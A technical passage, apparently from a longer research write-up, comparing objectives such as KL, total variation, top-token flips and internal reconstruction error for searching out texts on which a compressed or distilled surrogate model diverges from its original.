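| C | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.339 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.85 |

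KL ranks B first, just ahead of C. Total variation ranks C first and B second. The raw flip gives A and C the same score, although the models in A barely differ and those in C split 70 to 30 in opposite directions. D ranks C first, A second and B last.

A drawback of D is that it can score two identical models far higher than the pair in B. If both models gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, D would be −0.41. A search that maximized D would therefore move away from texts like B, where the surrogate assigns almost no probability to a token that the original produces one time in ten. This hardly matters if the surrogate will only decode greedily. If it will sample, forward KL is better for finding that kind of failure.

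D can also jump. Suppose that the original prefers "yes" to "no" by 0.01 nats and the surrogate prefers "no" by 2 nats, so D is 0.01. An edit that makes the original prefer "no" brings the models into agreement, and D drops to −2. The reverse edit would raise D by the same amount, but the gradient at −2 does not reflect this, because D there depends only on the surrogate. The search procedure of Thompson and colleagues scores every shortlisted edit exactly, so it would detect such a jump if the edit reached the shortlist.

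The largest D in a text is a better objective than the mean of D over all positions. D is strongly negative wherever both models are confident of the same token, so a few such positions could outweigh a clear flip elsewhere when D is averaged.

### Near-ties and rounding

Flips are most likely where a model is undecided. *R2R* (2025) compared a small model with a large one on 7.6 million tokens. The small model's next-token distribution had on average 3.8 times as much entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) where the two models diverged as where they didn't. A search for raw flips can therefore succeed by finding text with several almost equally good continuations, and it would mostly return case A.

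Prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely are easy to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for them to detect when a provider changes the model behind a service. They sent random short prompts three times each at temperature 0, which should always return the most likely token, and kept the prompts that produced different first tokens. For each of nine open models, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts qualified. They also tested 131 commercial services with up to 1,000 prompts each and found at least one such prompt for 73% of them.

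Tied prompts are useful for detecting changes to a model because almost any change breaks the tie. Chauvin and colleagues show that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes arbitrarily easy to detect at a tied prompt and almost impossible to detect at any other. Their method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. The same sensitivity is a problem for judging a surrogate, because the most likely token would flip for both an excellent copy and a mediocre one, so the flips are little help in telling which copy is better.

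In exact arithmetic, two logits would almost never be equal. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observed to rounding and to small variations between runs on the same hardware. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant digits. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, and between 32 and 64 only multiples of 0.25. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports exact ties for the highest logit at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. When a surrogate was very close to its original, ties accounted for most of the flips.

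Case A's margin of 0.04 nats is below this resolution. If the logits are between 8 and 16, the two tokens' logits would be either equal or 0.0625 apart. At such a position, even the original model's most likely token can depend on how the calculation is implemented. Felicio ran the same uncompressed model with two different low-level programs, and the most likely token changed at about 0.2% of positions.

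One remedy is to compute the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic, as Felicio did for every analysis of margins. This removes ties caused by rounding the logits, but errors from earlier layers remain. A search could also discard any flip with D below a minimum, such as 0.25 nats, the coarsest step in Felicio's data. That rule would drop A and keep C. Running the original twice under different settings would test more directly whether a flip is real.

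### How many flips a divergence implies

Researchers often report KL or total variation instead of flips, so a way to convert between these measures would be useful. Felicio measured all three for altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were altered in nine ways, including quantization, pruning (setting weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. With five collections of text, this gave 802 combinations of model, alteration and text. For most of the text, the original model generated a greedy continuation, and Felicio then ran both models on it. This method, called teacher forcing, gives both models the same prefix at every position, even after they disagree.

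The share of positions with a flip was close to the mean total variation. The ratio of flip share to mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the combinations. If a surrogate's mean total variation on ordinary text is 0.03, about 3% of positions should flip.

That ratio isn't mathematically necessary. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a small total variation can change which is most likely, while positions with a wide margin add total variation without such a change. If only two tokens compete and margins are evenly spread, the two effects balance exactly in the limit of small changes. In real text, narrow margins are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio, but the probabilities of tokens outside the top two also change, which lowers it. These departures largely cancel. Felicio also simulated random noise in the original model's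 logits, which reproduced the measured ratio with a median error of about 3%.

KL behaves differently because it grows with the square of a small change. Let Δ(v) be the difference between the surrogate's logit for token v and the original's. Then q(v) is proportional to p(v) · e^Δ(v), and

KL(p‖q) = ln E[e^Δ] − E[Δ] ≈ ½ · Var(Δ)

where the averages E and the variance are taken under p. The terms proportional to Δ cancel, so if every logit change doubles, KL becomes about four times as large. In case A, the surrogate shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.08 nats. The variance is 0.51 · 0.49 · 0.08² = 0.0016, and half of this is 0.0008, which matches the exact KL.

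The number of flips grows only in proportion to the average size of the surrogate's shifts. A position flips when the surrogate shifts the margin against the original's first choice by more than the margin itself. Let ρ be the share of positions per nat with margins close to zero, and s the average size of the shift. About half of the shifts favour the first choice and can't cause a flip, so the share of positions that flip is roughly ρ · s / 2. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.2 nats, it is 1%. KL grows as the square of s, so flips grow as the square root of KL. Felicio's measurements fit this relationship well up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, but flips grow faster above that.

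The number of flips for a given √KL varied about fourfold across models and texts. At a mean KL of 0.02 nats, the measured factors imply flips at 1.8% to 8.0% of positions. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions before taking the root. Suppose that one text has a KL of 0.01 nats at every position, while another has 0.25 nats at one position in 25 and zero elsewhere. Both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats, and the root of that mean is 0.1. Taking the root at each position and then averaging gives 0.1 for the first text but 0.02 for the second, so the second should have about a fifth as many flips. The maths problems resembled the second text because most of their tokens were nearly certain, while ordinary prose was more like the first.

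KL can put two results in the wrong order by flip rate when they come from different models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of results whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both the model and the text differed, the result with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. When the model and text were the same, KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs.

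### A practical test in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts a proposed token only if it is also the large model's most likely token, so every top-1 flip causes a rejection and reduces the speedup. With sampling, the probability of acceptance is exactly one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

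Felicio tested 43 pairs of large and draft models on maths problems. The draft was a compressed copy of the large model in 23 pairs and a smaller model from the same family in the other 20. Predicting the flip rate from total variation gave a mean error of 4.3% for the copies and 3.6% for the smaller models. Predicting it from KL gave errors of 9.3% and 12.5%, respectively, when the conversion factor came from the same task, and 16.6% and 43.5% when it came from a broader set of text. The result for smaller models is most relevant to distillation because those drafts were separate networks, not altered copies.

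A further test used vLLM, a common program for running language models, with two Qwen3 models as the large models. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with mean errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL was off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and by 18% to 22% on code. In the 43 pairs, predictions that treated each disagreement as independent were about two percentage points too high, because disagreements tend to cluster.

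Code was the hardest test for the conversions in general. Before generating a new set of Python solutions, Felicio recorded five predictions for how eight of the models would behave on it. The number of flips per unit of total variation stayed near one in all eight models (0.98 to 1.05), and flips still grew roughly as the square root of KL. The other three predictions, all about KL, failed in at least half of the models. The prediction that every method of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve failed in all eight, with deviations of up to 43%. Most of the earlier results would also have failed this strict test.

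Total variation also had problems in a second test, which used three models outside the original 19. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, the ratio on code fell to 0.91, and only 58% of the code results were inside the range that had covered 95% of the earlier results.

### Text chosen to be extreme

All of Felicio's results are averages over ordinary text, but a search looks for unusual text. At a single position, the ratio of flips to total variation can be almost anything. It is 50 in case A, zero in case B and 2.5 in case C. The ratio can still average close to one over thousands of varied positions, but a search doesn't draw positions at random.

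Maximizing D selects positions where the surrogate's error disfavors the original model's most likely token, so the assumption that half of the errors are harmless no longer applies. Maximizing total variation can instead select positions where the most likely token does not change. For example, suppose both models give the same token a probability of 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.9 thinly over disjoint sets of tokens. Total variation is then 0.9, although both models have the same most likely token.

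The square-root relation should also fail, because it depends on the changes being small. In case C the approximation gives a KL of 0.30, close to the exact 0.339, but in case B it gives 1.0, nearly three times the exact 0.367. A search that maximizes KL might also push almost all of a text's divergence into one position. For a text of 100 tokens, averaging before taking the root would then overstate the typical √KL tenfold, whereas the largest overstatement Felicio measured was about threefold. Moving from prose to code disturbed several of the conversions, and optimized strings may differ from ordinary text much more than code does.

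Two inequalities hold for any text, regardless of how a program found it. Felicio proves that a flip requires total variation of at least half the gap in probability between the original model's two most likely tokens. The surrogate must close that gap by lowering the probability of the top token, raising that of another token, or both, and neither change can exceed the total variation. In case B, the gap is 0.8 and the total variation is 0.099, below the required 0.4, so a flip is impossible.

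This result also limits the share of positions that can flip in a whole text. For any threshold h, that share is at most the share of positions with a gap below h, plus 2/h times the mean total variation. If 5% of positions have a gap below 0.2 and mean total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of positions can flip. On ordinary text the figure would be nearer 1%. Across Felicio's data, surrogates typically reached 16% of the limit, so a search might find text with about six times as many flips as the usual ratio suggests before reaching the limit.

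The other inequality comes from Deiseroth and colleagues. If the original's most likely token isn't also the surrogate's, the surrogate gives it a probability of at most one half, which is a loss of at least 0.693 nats. The share of flips is therefore at most the surrogate's mean loss on the original's most likely tokens, divided by 0.693. A mean loss of 0.07 nats, for example, allows flips at no more than about 10% of positions. A high loss doesn't guarantee any flips, because the surrogate may rank the same token first but give it a low probability.

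A search runs both models, so it can count flips directly instead of estimating them from a divergence. Felicio's ratio is more useful as a baseline for judging what the search returns. With a mean total variation of 0.03, an ordinary passage of 100 tokens should contain about three flips. Finding one more is therefore of little interest unless both models have a wide margin or the flip concerns something that matters. The baseline is provisional for distilled models, because Felicio did not test distillation and warns that the ratio may not hold where a surrogate's errors don't resemble random noise.

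## Divergence over a generated continuation

A divergence or a flip at one position doesn't show how much the rest of the continuation will differ. A small early difference can lead to entirely different replies from the two models, or it can disappear after a word or two. An objective that compares whole continuations (rollouts) captures these later effects, but it takes more compute and is harder for a search to maximize.

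### The chain rule

Let x be the prompt and y a continuation with tokens y₁ … y_T, the last of which marks the end of the text. Write zₜ for the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the continuation. The original generates y with probability P(y), the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(y) = p(y₁ | z₁) · p(y₂ | z₂) · … · p(y_T | z_T)

The surrogate's probability, Q(y), is the same product with q in place of p. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns the products into a sum:

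ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) = Σₜ ln( p(yₜ | zₜ) / q(yₜ | zₜ) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average of this sum over continuations from the original. For a given prefix zₜ, averaging the term for position t over the original's possible next tokens gives the ordinary next-token KL at that prefix. That leaves only the average over prefixes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | zₜ) ‖ q(· | zₜ) ) ], where the original generates the prefixes zₜ

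This is the chain rule for KL. It is exact and does not assume that the models' disagreements at different positions are independent. An edit to the prompt can therefore raise the total either by increasing the disagreement at prefixes the original model already tends to generate, or by making the original model generate more of the prefixes where the models disagree.

Adding one token to the "yes" and "no" example shows this. The original answers "yes" with probability 0.90 and "no" with probability 0.10, while the surrogate gives them probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, so the KL for the first token is 0.367 nats. Suppose that after "no" the original gives a reason with probability 0.90 and stops with probability 0.10, that the surrogate's probabilities are reversed, and that the two models agree on everything else. The KL after "no" is 1.758 nats, but the original reaches that prefix with probability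 0.10, so the total KL is 0.367 + 0.10 · 1.758, or 0.54 nats.

### Which model generates the text

The prefixes don't have to come from the original. The surrogate can generate them, or the search can use a fixed text. The program can compute forward KL at each position in every case, but the weight of each prefix changes:

| Source of the text | Weight of the prefix "no" | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|
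| Original, sampling | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Surrogate, sampling | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Original, greedy decoding | 0 | 0.37 |
| Fixed text beginning with "no" | 1 | 2.12 |

Only the 0.54 figure is a KL between the two models' distributions over continuations. Computing the KL in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), requires sampling text from the surrogate and using the reverse KL at each position. Its value here is 0.10 nats.

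When the surrogate generates the text, the score barely reflects behaviour that the surrogate has lost. In the example, the surrogate so rarely begins with "no" that its failure to give reasons hardly affects the score.

Text from the original doesn't show what the surrogate does after its own mistakes. For example, a surrogate might copy the original perfectly, except that at every token it has a 1% chance of starting to repeat itself endlessly, which the original practically never does. On the original's text, the next-token KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, at every position. The surrogate would look excellent by that average, yet 63% of its own 100-token replies would break down. Reverse KL on the surrogate's text would be very large for the same fault. A search for both kinds of failure could compute both directions and take the larger, which would roughly double the computation.

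Measuring divergence on a fixed text takes the least compute, since neither model has to generate anything, but the text may consist of prefixes that neither model would produce. Deiseroth and colleagues compared Llama-2-13B's greedy continuations with the Wikipedia passages that the prompts came from. The model usually departed from the passage almost at once, although the passages were in its training data, according to the paper. Low divergence between a model and its surrogate on such passages is therefore weak evidence about the replies users would see.

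### Estimating the divergence from samples

A model can generate infinitely many continuations, so a program has to estimate the sum over them. The simplest estimate draws M continuations from the original and averages ln( P(y) / Q(y) ). It is correct on average, and its variance is the variance of a single log ratio, divided by M. But a single log ratio can be negative or far from the true value. For the first token in the example, it is −0.10 nine times out of ten and 4.61 otherwise, while the true KL is 0.367. With ten samples, there is a 35% chance that "no" never comes up, which makes the estimate −0.10.

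Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise with Rao-Blackwellization, a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is computable. The program still samples continuations to get the prefixes. At each prefix, however, it computes the full next-token KL instead of the log ratio for the one token that came up:

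Estimate = (1/M) · Σ KL( p(· | zₜ) ‖ q(· | zₜ) ), summed over all positions in all M continuations

Only the choice of prefixes is still random. The estimate can't be negative, because each term is a KL divergence, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of plain sampling. In the two-token example, the standard deviation of an estimate from one continuation falls from 1.98 nats to 0.53, so plain sampling would need about 14 times as many continuations for the same precision. The method adds little computation because the models compute their full next-token distributions anyway.

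The gain was smaller on real models. Amini and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews with the same model before fine-tuning, using 512 short prompts and 4,000 continuations of each. The mean KL was 6.76. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for plain sampling and 0.11 for their estimator, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. With ten, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03.

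These standard deviations appear to describe the average over all 512 prompts, but a search needs a score for each text. If the errors on different prompts are independent, the typical standard deviation for one prompt would be about 23 times larger (the square root of 512), or roughly 3.6 for plain sampling and 2.5 for the improved estimator. Both are large relative to the mean of 6.76.

Another estimator, common in reinforcement learning, adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero and makes every sample's value nonnegative. In the same test, this estimator gave 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54, compared with 0.16 for plain sampling. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) becomes enormous when a sampled continuation is far more probable under the second model than under the first. A search for disagreement may well lead to prompts where this happens, so the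 estimator seems a poor choice for such a search.

The benefit of lower variance in training is less clear. Models that Amini and colleagues trained with their estimator made up 76% of those with the best tradeoffs between reward and KL. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tried the same kind of estimator in a different training program and found no measurable gain. Training averages noise over many updates, but a search keeps the highest of many scores, so it tends to select a text whose score is too high. If 256 variants of a text had the same true score, and their estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2.5, the highest estimate would be about 7 points too high. Scoring the selected variant again on new continuations would reveal the error.

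### One greedy continuation

Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help combine several fine-tuned models into one. It uses a form of teacher forcing in which a reference model answers each input greedily and the second model runs over the same reply. It then averages the divergence over the reply's positions.

Touayouch and colleagues acknowledge that sampling the prefixes would be more accurate. A single greedy reply gives no weight to anything the reference model does less often, such as beginning with "no" in the example.

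On ordinary task inputs, rather than inputs found by search, the measure predicted performance fairly well. They ranked seven models, each fine-tuned for one classification task, by divergence from each task's specialist. The rank correlation between closeness to the specialist and accuracy on its task averaged 0.77 for KL and 0.82 for Jensen-Shannon divergence, though it was only about 0.3 for one task. Each ranking included the specialist itself, which raises the correlation. The replies were short labels, so the result is weak evidence about long continuations.

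*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* applied a similar method to longer replies. One model answered real user prompts, both models scored the answers, and the method ranked positions by KL divided by the sum of the two models' entropies. The top positions mostly showed low-level differences, such as how the models format equations and headings, and the method did not find more interesting differences in behaviour.

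Dividing by entropy is meant to favour positions where the models disagree over positions where both are uncertain. A high score does not guarantee that their top tokens differ. The first token of the example scores 1.10, although "yes" is the top token for both models. A 70/30 split in opposite directions, where the top tokens do differ, scores only 0.28 because both models are less certain.

### Adding up or averaging over length

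The chain rule sums the next-token KLs, while Touayouch and colleagues average them, and a search can exploit either choice. If the models differ by 0.02 nats at every token, the total is 1 nat for a 50-token reply and 10 nats for a 500-token reply. Maximizing the total therefore favors prompts that ask for long answers, even when the surrogate is no worse per token on them.

Averaging has the opposite bias. If the models disagree by 5 nats at one token and agree everywhere else, the average is 0.5 nats in a ten-token reply and 0.025 nats in a 200-token reply. The search would tend to find prompts with very short answers, and a serious error in the middle of a long argument would barely raise the average.

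The simplest remedy is to compare the same number of tokens for every prompt, such as the first 100. All the terms are non-negative, so the total over the first 100 tokens cannot exceed the total for the full continuation. If one model would end its reply early, the end token contributes to the divergence at that position. One extreme token can still dominate the total, which is a reason to cap each token's contribution.

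### The first divergent token

For greedy decoding, a simpler measure is the number of tokens before the first flip on the original's greedy continuation, or the continuation's full length if there is no flip. Deiseroth and colleagues call this the first divergent token. They call the total number of flips on that continuation the share of divergent tokens, which is how many times someone would have to correct the surrogate to keep it on that text.

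The first divergence is at the same place whichever model generates the text, because both generate the same tokens up to that point. The share of divergent tokens can depend on which model generates the text, since the two may continue differently afterwards.

Results from 2023 for compressed copies of Llama-2-7B show that perplexity is a poor indicator of the first divergence. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 5.472 on the test text.

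| What the copy stores in 8 bits | Perplexity | Mean tokens before the first divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, with special handling of outliers | 5.505 | 36.1 |
| 150 components chosen by perplexity | 5.500 | 46.3 |
| 150 components chosen by perplexity on the original's own text | 5.490 | 54.1 |
| 150 components chosen by first divergence | 5.489 | 71.7 |

The last two copies differ by 0.001 in perplexity, but one matches the original for a third longer. Deiseroth and colleagues chose that copy's components using the same measure, so some advantage was likely. In one example, the prompt was a passage about a church in Texas that ended with "The church was". The original went on to describe the church's Gothic Revival style, while the fully compressed copy named a street where the church had supposedly once stood. The two continuations diverged at the first token, although the copy's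 average benchmark score was 50.81 and the original's was 50.79.

Long greedy continuations rarely match exactly, even for a good surrogate. If the two models' most likely tokens differ at 1% of positions, and these differences are independent, the chance that a 100-token continuation matches exactly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Half of all continuations would diverge within 69 tokens, and fewer than 1% would still match after 500.

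In practice flips are not independent, because they cluster at near-ties and some kinds of text contain many more near-ties than others. Suppose that half of the prompts have a flip rate of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%, for an average of 1%. In the low-rate half, 82% of continuations have no flip in the first 100 tokens, compared with 16% in the other half. The overall figure is 49%, whereas a uniform 1% rate would give 37%. An estimate based on the average flip rate therefore tends to overstate how many continuations diverge overall and understate how many diverge on the harder prompts.

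The 1% rate also applies only when both models have the same prefix. Once a surrogate generates on its own and picks a different token, its later prefixes differ too.

Like a raw flip, the first divergent token is a weak search objective because most edits leave it unchanged. A search could instead maximize the largest margin score D along the original model's greedy continuation. Apart from ties, this maximum is positive exactly when the two models' greedy continuations differ.

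### Which differences change the reasoning

Two continuations can diverge over a trivial difference in wording, such as "let us" instead of "let's". *R2R* tried to distinguish such differences from those that change the later reasoning. It used two models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. The smaller model was therefore not distilled from the larger one, but it can serve as its surrogate.

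The 32B model answered about 2,000 questions, and the 1.5B model then predicted each token of the answers. Wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, the 32B model continued from the 1.5B model's token to the end of the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared this sentence with the one in the original answer and judged whether the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed.

| Type of question | Positions where the token differs | Positions where it changes the reasoning | Share of differences that do |
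|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

Slightly more than half of the differences were harmless by this test, but the rest add up over a long answer. When each model worked alone on competition maths problems from AIME, their final answers differed on 45% of the questions. The large model answered 57% correctly and the small one 12%.

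Two checks support the labels. In the first, the small model chose every token except those labelled as changing the reasoning, and the combination solved 16 of 17 AIME questions that the 32B model had solved. In the second, a small network was trained to predict when to hand over to the large model. Accuracy on AIME was 55% when the network learned to hand over only for differences that change the reasoning, compared with 40% when it learned to hand over for every difference, even though the large model supplied slightly more of the tokens in the latter case (14.4% instead of 12.4%).

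However, "harmless" means harmless if the large model takes over immediately. A large model that recovers well from a bad start may correctly finish a sentence that the small model would have got wrong, so the test probably understates the damage when a surrogate runs alone. The test also stops at the end of the sentence, so it would miss an error that only matters a page later.

A search could use the method to check its results. At each flip, it would continue from both tokens with the same model and compare the continuations. This is too slow to do for every candidate, since labelling the 7.6 million tokens took 2.3 days on eight GPUs. It is more practical for the few texts that a search returns, and it would remove trivial flips between "let us" and "let's", which can't be identified from a divergence score.

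### Searching with a continuation score

Regenerating the continuation after every edit can make the score jump abruptly. Deiseroth and colleagues point out that greedy decoding is a discontinuous function of the logits. If the original model's two most likely first tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny edit to the prompt can swap their order and change the whole reply. The divergence is then measured on a different text and may be much higher or lower than before. Sampling makes the expected score smooth, because a small change in probability changes the average only slightly, but it brings back the noise in each estimate.

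A gradient computed on a fixed continuation captures only part of an edit's effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, writes the gradient of the expected estimate as two sums, one for the change in each token's divergence on the sampled text and one for the change in that text's probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that in training, the full gradient includes, for each token, the divergence of everything after it, whereas the usual token-by-token version includes only the divergence at that token.

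*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the token-by-token version is generally biased but less noisy. Under the paper's assumptions, its variance grows at most with the square of the length, while the full version's variance can grow with the fourth power. These results are for gradients with respect to a model's weights, but a gradient with respect to the prompt splits in the same way.

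One compromise is to hold the continuation fixed for several rounds of edits and then regenerate it. While it is fixed, each candidate prompt takes only one pass through each model, and the score changes smoothly. But the search may find a prompt after which the original model would never produce the old continuation, which makes the divergence on it irrelevant. Regenerating the continuation shows whether the models still disagree.

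*Prompts have evil twins* shows that a search over tokens can work with a divergence over continuations, although it solves a different problem. It uses one model and two prompts, and it minimizes the divergence. Given a prompt x*, it looks for another prompt x that leads the same model to the same distribution of replies. The objective is

KL( P(· | x*) ‖ P(· | x) ) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ln P(yᵢ | x*) − ln P(yᵢ | x) ], with replies y₁ … yₙ sampled after x*

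Here each yᵢ is a whole reply. The prompt x* never changes, so the program samples the replies once (100 in the main experiment) and reuses them for every edit, which keeps the score from fluctuating due to resampling. The first logarithm doesn't depend on x, so the search only has to maximize the total log-probability of those replies given x.

The experiment used Vicuna-7B and 100 prompts from a set of instructions. As a baseline, GPT-4 read the replies and guessed each prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", it guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", whose KL from the original prompt was 16.3. Starting from that guess, the search found a half-garbled string with a KL of 4.4. The search's strings beat GPT-4's guesses on 92% of the prompts when it started from those guesses, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

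The shortcut does not carry over directly to a search for disagreement between two models, because the prompt being edited also produces the replies, so every edit changes the distribution they should come from. Amini and colleagues give a formula for reusing old samples in training, which weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A search could do the same after an edit to the prompt, but the weights would quickly become useless. A KL of 16.3 between a prompt and its paraphrase means that a typical reply to one is about ten million times less probable after the other. The method might work for edits that barely change the replies.

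The garbled strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Gemini Pro and 62 of 100 of its own. A string that looks like nonsense can therefore have much the same meaning for different models, so a search that returns garbled text hasn't necessarily found text that the surrogate can't handle.

A model may process two prompts differently even when its replies to them are similar. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared optimized prompts with their natural counterparts by converting each layer's output into a next-token distribution. In instruction-tuned models, the two distributions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. A divergence computed only on the final output would not capture the difference in the middle layers.

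## Reconstruction error inside the network

A search can also look for text on which the surrogate's internal activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, are furthest from the original's. This works best for surrogates that keep the original's structure, because each of their vectors has a counterpart in the original. A distilled student may have fewer or narrower layers, so comparing its activations with the original's usually requires a learned map between them.

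Unlike output divergence alone, internal reconstruction error can show which layer of a surrogate fails. However, a large internal error sometimes changes the output much less than a small one does.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

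z = φ( W_enc · h + b_enc )

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The function φ sets most entries to zero, either by removing negative values (ReLU) or by keeping only the K largest (TopK). The second step multiplies each active feature's column of W_dec by its activation, adds up the results and adds a constant vector, b_dec.

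A transcoder has the same form but a different target. If x is the input to an MLP layer and y is the layer's true output, the transcoder computes

a = φ( W_in · x + b_in )

ŷ = W_out · a + b_out

and training pushes ŷ towards y. An SAE receives the vector that it has to rebuild, whereas a transcoder has to predict y without seeing it. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer. An SAE can't, because the layer has to run first to produce h.

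### Scaling the error

The basic measure is the squared error ‖ĥ − h‖², the sum of the squared differences over all entries of the vector. Activations in some layers are much larger than in others, so researchers usually divide by a measure of size. Two common versions are

NMSE = ‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖²

FVU = Σ ‖ĥ − h‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

NMSE, the normalized mean squared error, divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared size of the activation. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the squared error by the activations' squared distance from their mean h̄, with both quantities summed over a sample of positions. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and a surrogate that always returned the mean would score 1. A value above 1 is therefore worse than always returning the mean.

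NMSE and FVU can differ greatly when the activations share a large mean. Suppose the mean has length 100 and each activation differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 10. An error of length 5 then gives an NMSE of 25/10,100, or about 0.0025, and an FVU of 25/100, or 0.25. The NMSE looks excellent even though the surrogate has lost a quarter of the variance among activations.

Like the circuit score of Wu and colleagues, NMSE can be large because its denominator is small. A squared error of 0.5 on a squared activation of 1 gives an NMSE of 0.5, while a squared error of 4 on a squared activation of 100 gives 0.04. FVU has the same weakness if the program computes the variance from the candidate text. A text that repeats one word may have nearly identical activations throughout, which makes its variance small and its FVU large.

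Dividing by a fixed scale for each layer, such as the average squared activation on ordinary text, removes this problem. But the search can then favor text with unusually large activations, where even a modest relative error is large in absolute terms. A compromise is to divide by the larger of the fixed scale and the activation's squared size.

The first position or two in a text need separate treatment. In many transformers, the activation at the first token is far larger than at any other. Suppose it has a squared size of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 1,000, while each of the next 99 positions has a squared size of 100 and a squared error of 50. Dividing the total error by the total squared size gives 0.006, but leaving out the first position gives 0.5. The surrogate may also fail to reconstruct the very large activation, in which case that position accounts for most of the total error.

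The first activation also depends only on the first token. Edits to later tokens can't change its error, so the error can't help the search choose between those edits. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave out the first two positions when they evaluate transcoders, and a search could do the same.

### Four internal objectives

Let hₗ be the original's activation at layer l, ĥₗ the surrogate's version of it, and cₗ the scale for that layer. The main options are:

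| Objective | Formula | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Error at one layer | ‖ĥₗ − hₗ‖² / cₗ | The surrogate's activation at layer l is far from the original's |
| Error summed over layers | Σₗ ‖ĥₗ − hₗ‖² / cₗ | The error is very large at a few layers or moderate at many |
| Mismatch in one feature | (âᵢ − aᵢ)² | Feature i is much more active in one model than in the other |
| Patched output KL | KL( p ‖ p[hₗ ← ĥₗ] ) | Swapping in this one activation changes the original's prediction |

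Reconstruction error at one layer takes the least compute to measure. For an SAE halfway up the original model, the program needs to run only the lower half of the model and the SAE, although a fluency penalty still needs a full pass through the model used to score fluency.

Summing over layers can count the same error many times. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an error from the first layer may persist through all the later ones. In a 28-layer model, the sum could include that error 28 times, but an error of the same size from the last layer only once. A search that maximizes the sum therefore tends to favour text on which the early layers fail.

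Measuring one feature makes sense when a researcher cares about something specific, such as a feature that is active when the model refuses a request. However, a single feature works poorly as an objective because its activation is zero on most text. When the feature is inactive in both models, the mismatch is zero, and most edits don't change it. The program can instead compare the values before φ sets the negative ones to zero. These values change gradually, but comparing them also rewards differences between values far below zero, which have no effect later in the network.

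Patched output KL measures how much the reconstruction error at layer l changes the original model's output. The program runs the original up to layer l, replaces hₗ with the reconstruction, and continues through the original's remaining layers. The score is the next-token KL between the normal prediction and the patched one. Computing it requires a second pass through the later layers.

### Errors that build up

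Internal error depends on whether each replaced layer receives activations from the original model or from the surrogate running on its own. Errors can compound from layer to layer only in the second case.

Suppose that each of 18 layers adds an error of length 1 in the same direction. When each layer receives the original model's activations, the measured error is 1 at every layer. When the surrogate runs on its own, the final error is 18 if each layer passes on the error it receives unchanged, 8.5 if each layer shrinks it by 10%, and 46 if each layer enlarges it by 10%. If the errors point in unrelated directions and pass through unchanged, the final error is about 4.2, the square root of 18.

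The replacement layers may also pass errors on differently from the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how transcoders and the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between their Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the matrices match up to scale. A transcoder can therefore closely match an MLP layer's output on the original model's activations but respond quite differently when its input already contains an error.

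*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* measured errors in a surrogate running on its own. The surrogate kept the MLP layers of the older base model, with a transcoder beside each one to supply the difference from the original:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

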